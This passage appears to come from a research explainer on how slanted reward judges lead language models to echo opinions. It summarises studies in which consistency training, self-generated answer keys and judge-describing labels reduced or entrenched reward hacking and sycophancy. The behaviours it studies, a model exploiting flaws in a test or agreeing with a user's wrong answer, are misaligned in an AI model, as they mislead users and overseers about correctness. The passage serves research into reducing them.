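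Consistency training can also strengthen a fault that is already stable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults, then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself. Reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a test, declined in 63% of runs, but sycophancy declined in only 25%. The most extreme method trains a model so that its internal activations on a prompt with a biasing cue match its activations on the same prompt without the cue. This method cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19.

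Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking takes many forms that break down when the prompt changes, whereas agreeing with the user is one simple habit that persists. An echoed opinion is probably more like agreeing with the user. If the policy already recommends the charge however the question is worded, training it to agree with itself will reinforce the recommendation. The effect depends on the starting model, since sycophancy rose by about 20 points in base Llama models but hardly changed in instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani advise developers to correct stable faults before consistency training and to test again afterwards. Taking the target answers from the starting model, before the judge has influenced it, might also help. In one of their reward-hacking tests, mixing in answers from the original instruction-tuned model made the training more effective.

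Yue and Vance's replacement for the judge carries the same risk. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and used the most common one as the answer key if at least 20 agreed. Training on this key earned an average reward within 0.2 points, on a 100-point scale, of training on the real answer key. The models also refused to answer only about one in ten of the questions about former states' capitals that they had known the answers to. The method would be a poor choice for a contested question, because a model that supports the charge in 70% of its answers would usually pass the threshold and then learn to support it every time.

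### Describing the judge to the policy

A developer can tell the policy about a slant in the reward instead of correcting it. In the evaluation-conditioned training of Harris and colleagues, each training prompt describes the evaluator. At deployment, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training, in the hope that the policy will adapt its answers to that evaluator.

Their political experiment used the slanted articles described earlier. One group of models was trained on articles labeled with the editorial position behind them, such as "strong progressive". At test time, the label was "unbiased", which had never appeared in training. These models were even-handed on 64.8% of paired prompts, compared with 49.8% for models trained without labels and 49.4% for models trained with shuffled labels. Since shuffled labels did not help, the gain came from matching each label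 to its article, not just from extra text in the prompt. But the untrained model had scored 82.0%, so the labels recovered less than half of the even-handedness lost in the slanted training.

That experiment used supervised fine-tuning. In a second one, Harris and colleagues used PPO to train a model to check single-digit sums, with a reward that often favored agreeing with a user's wrong answer. They trained it with labels describing how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the label at test time described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. That average covers nine runs. In six the model learned to use the label, and in three it remained sycophantic.

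To reduce the echo on the congestion charge, a developer could train under several judges with known stance gaps, state each judge's leaning in the prompt, and deploy the assistant with the description of a judge with no leaning. This takes little work beyond measuring the gaps, but it requires judges with different leanings. With a single judge, every prompt would carry the same description, and the policy could score just as well without learning what it means.
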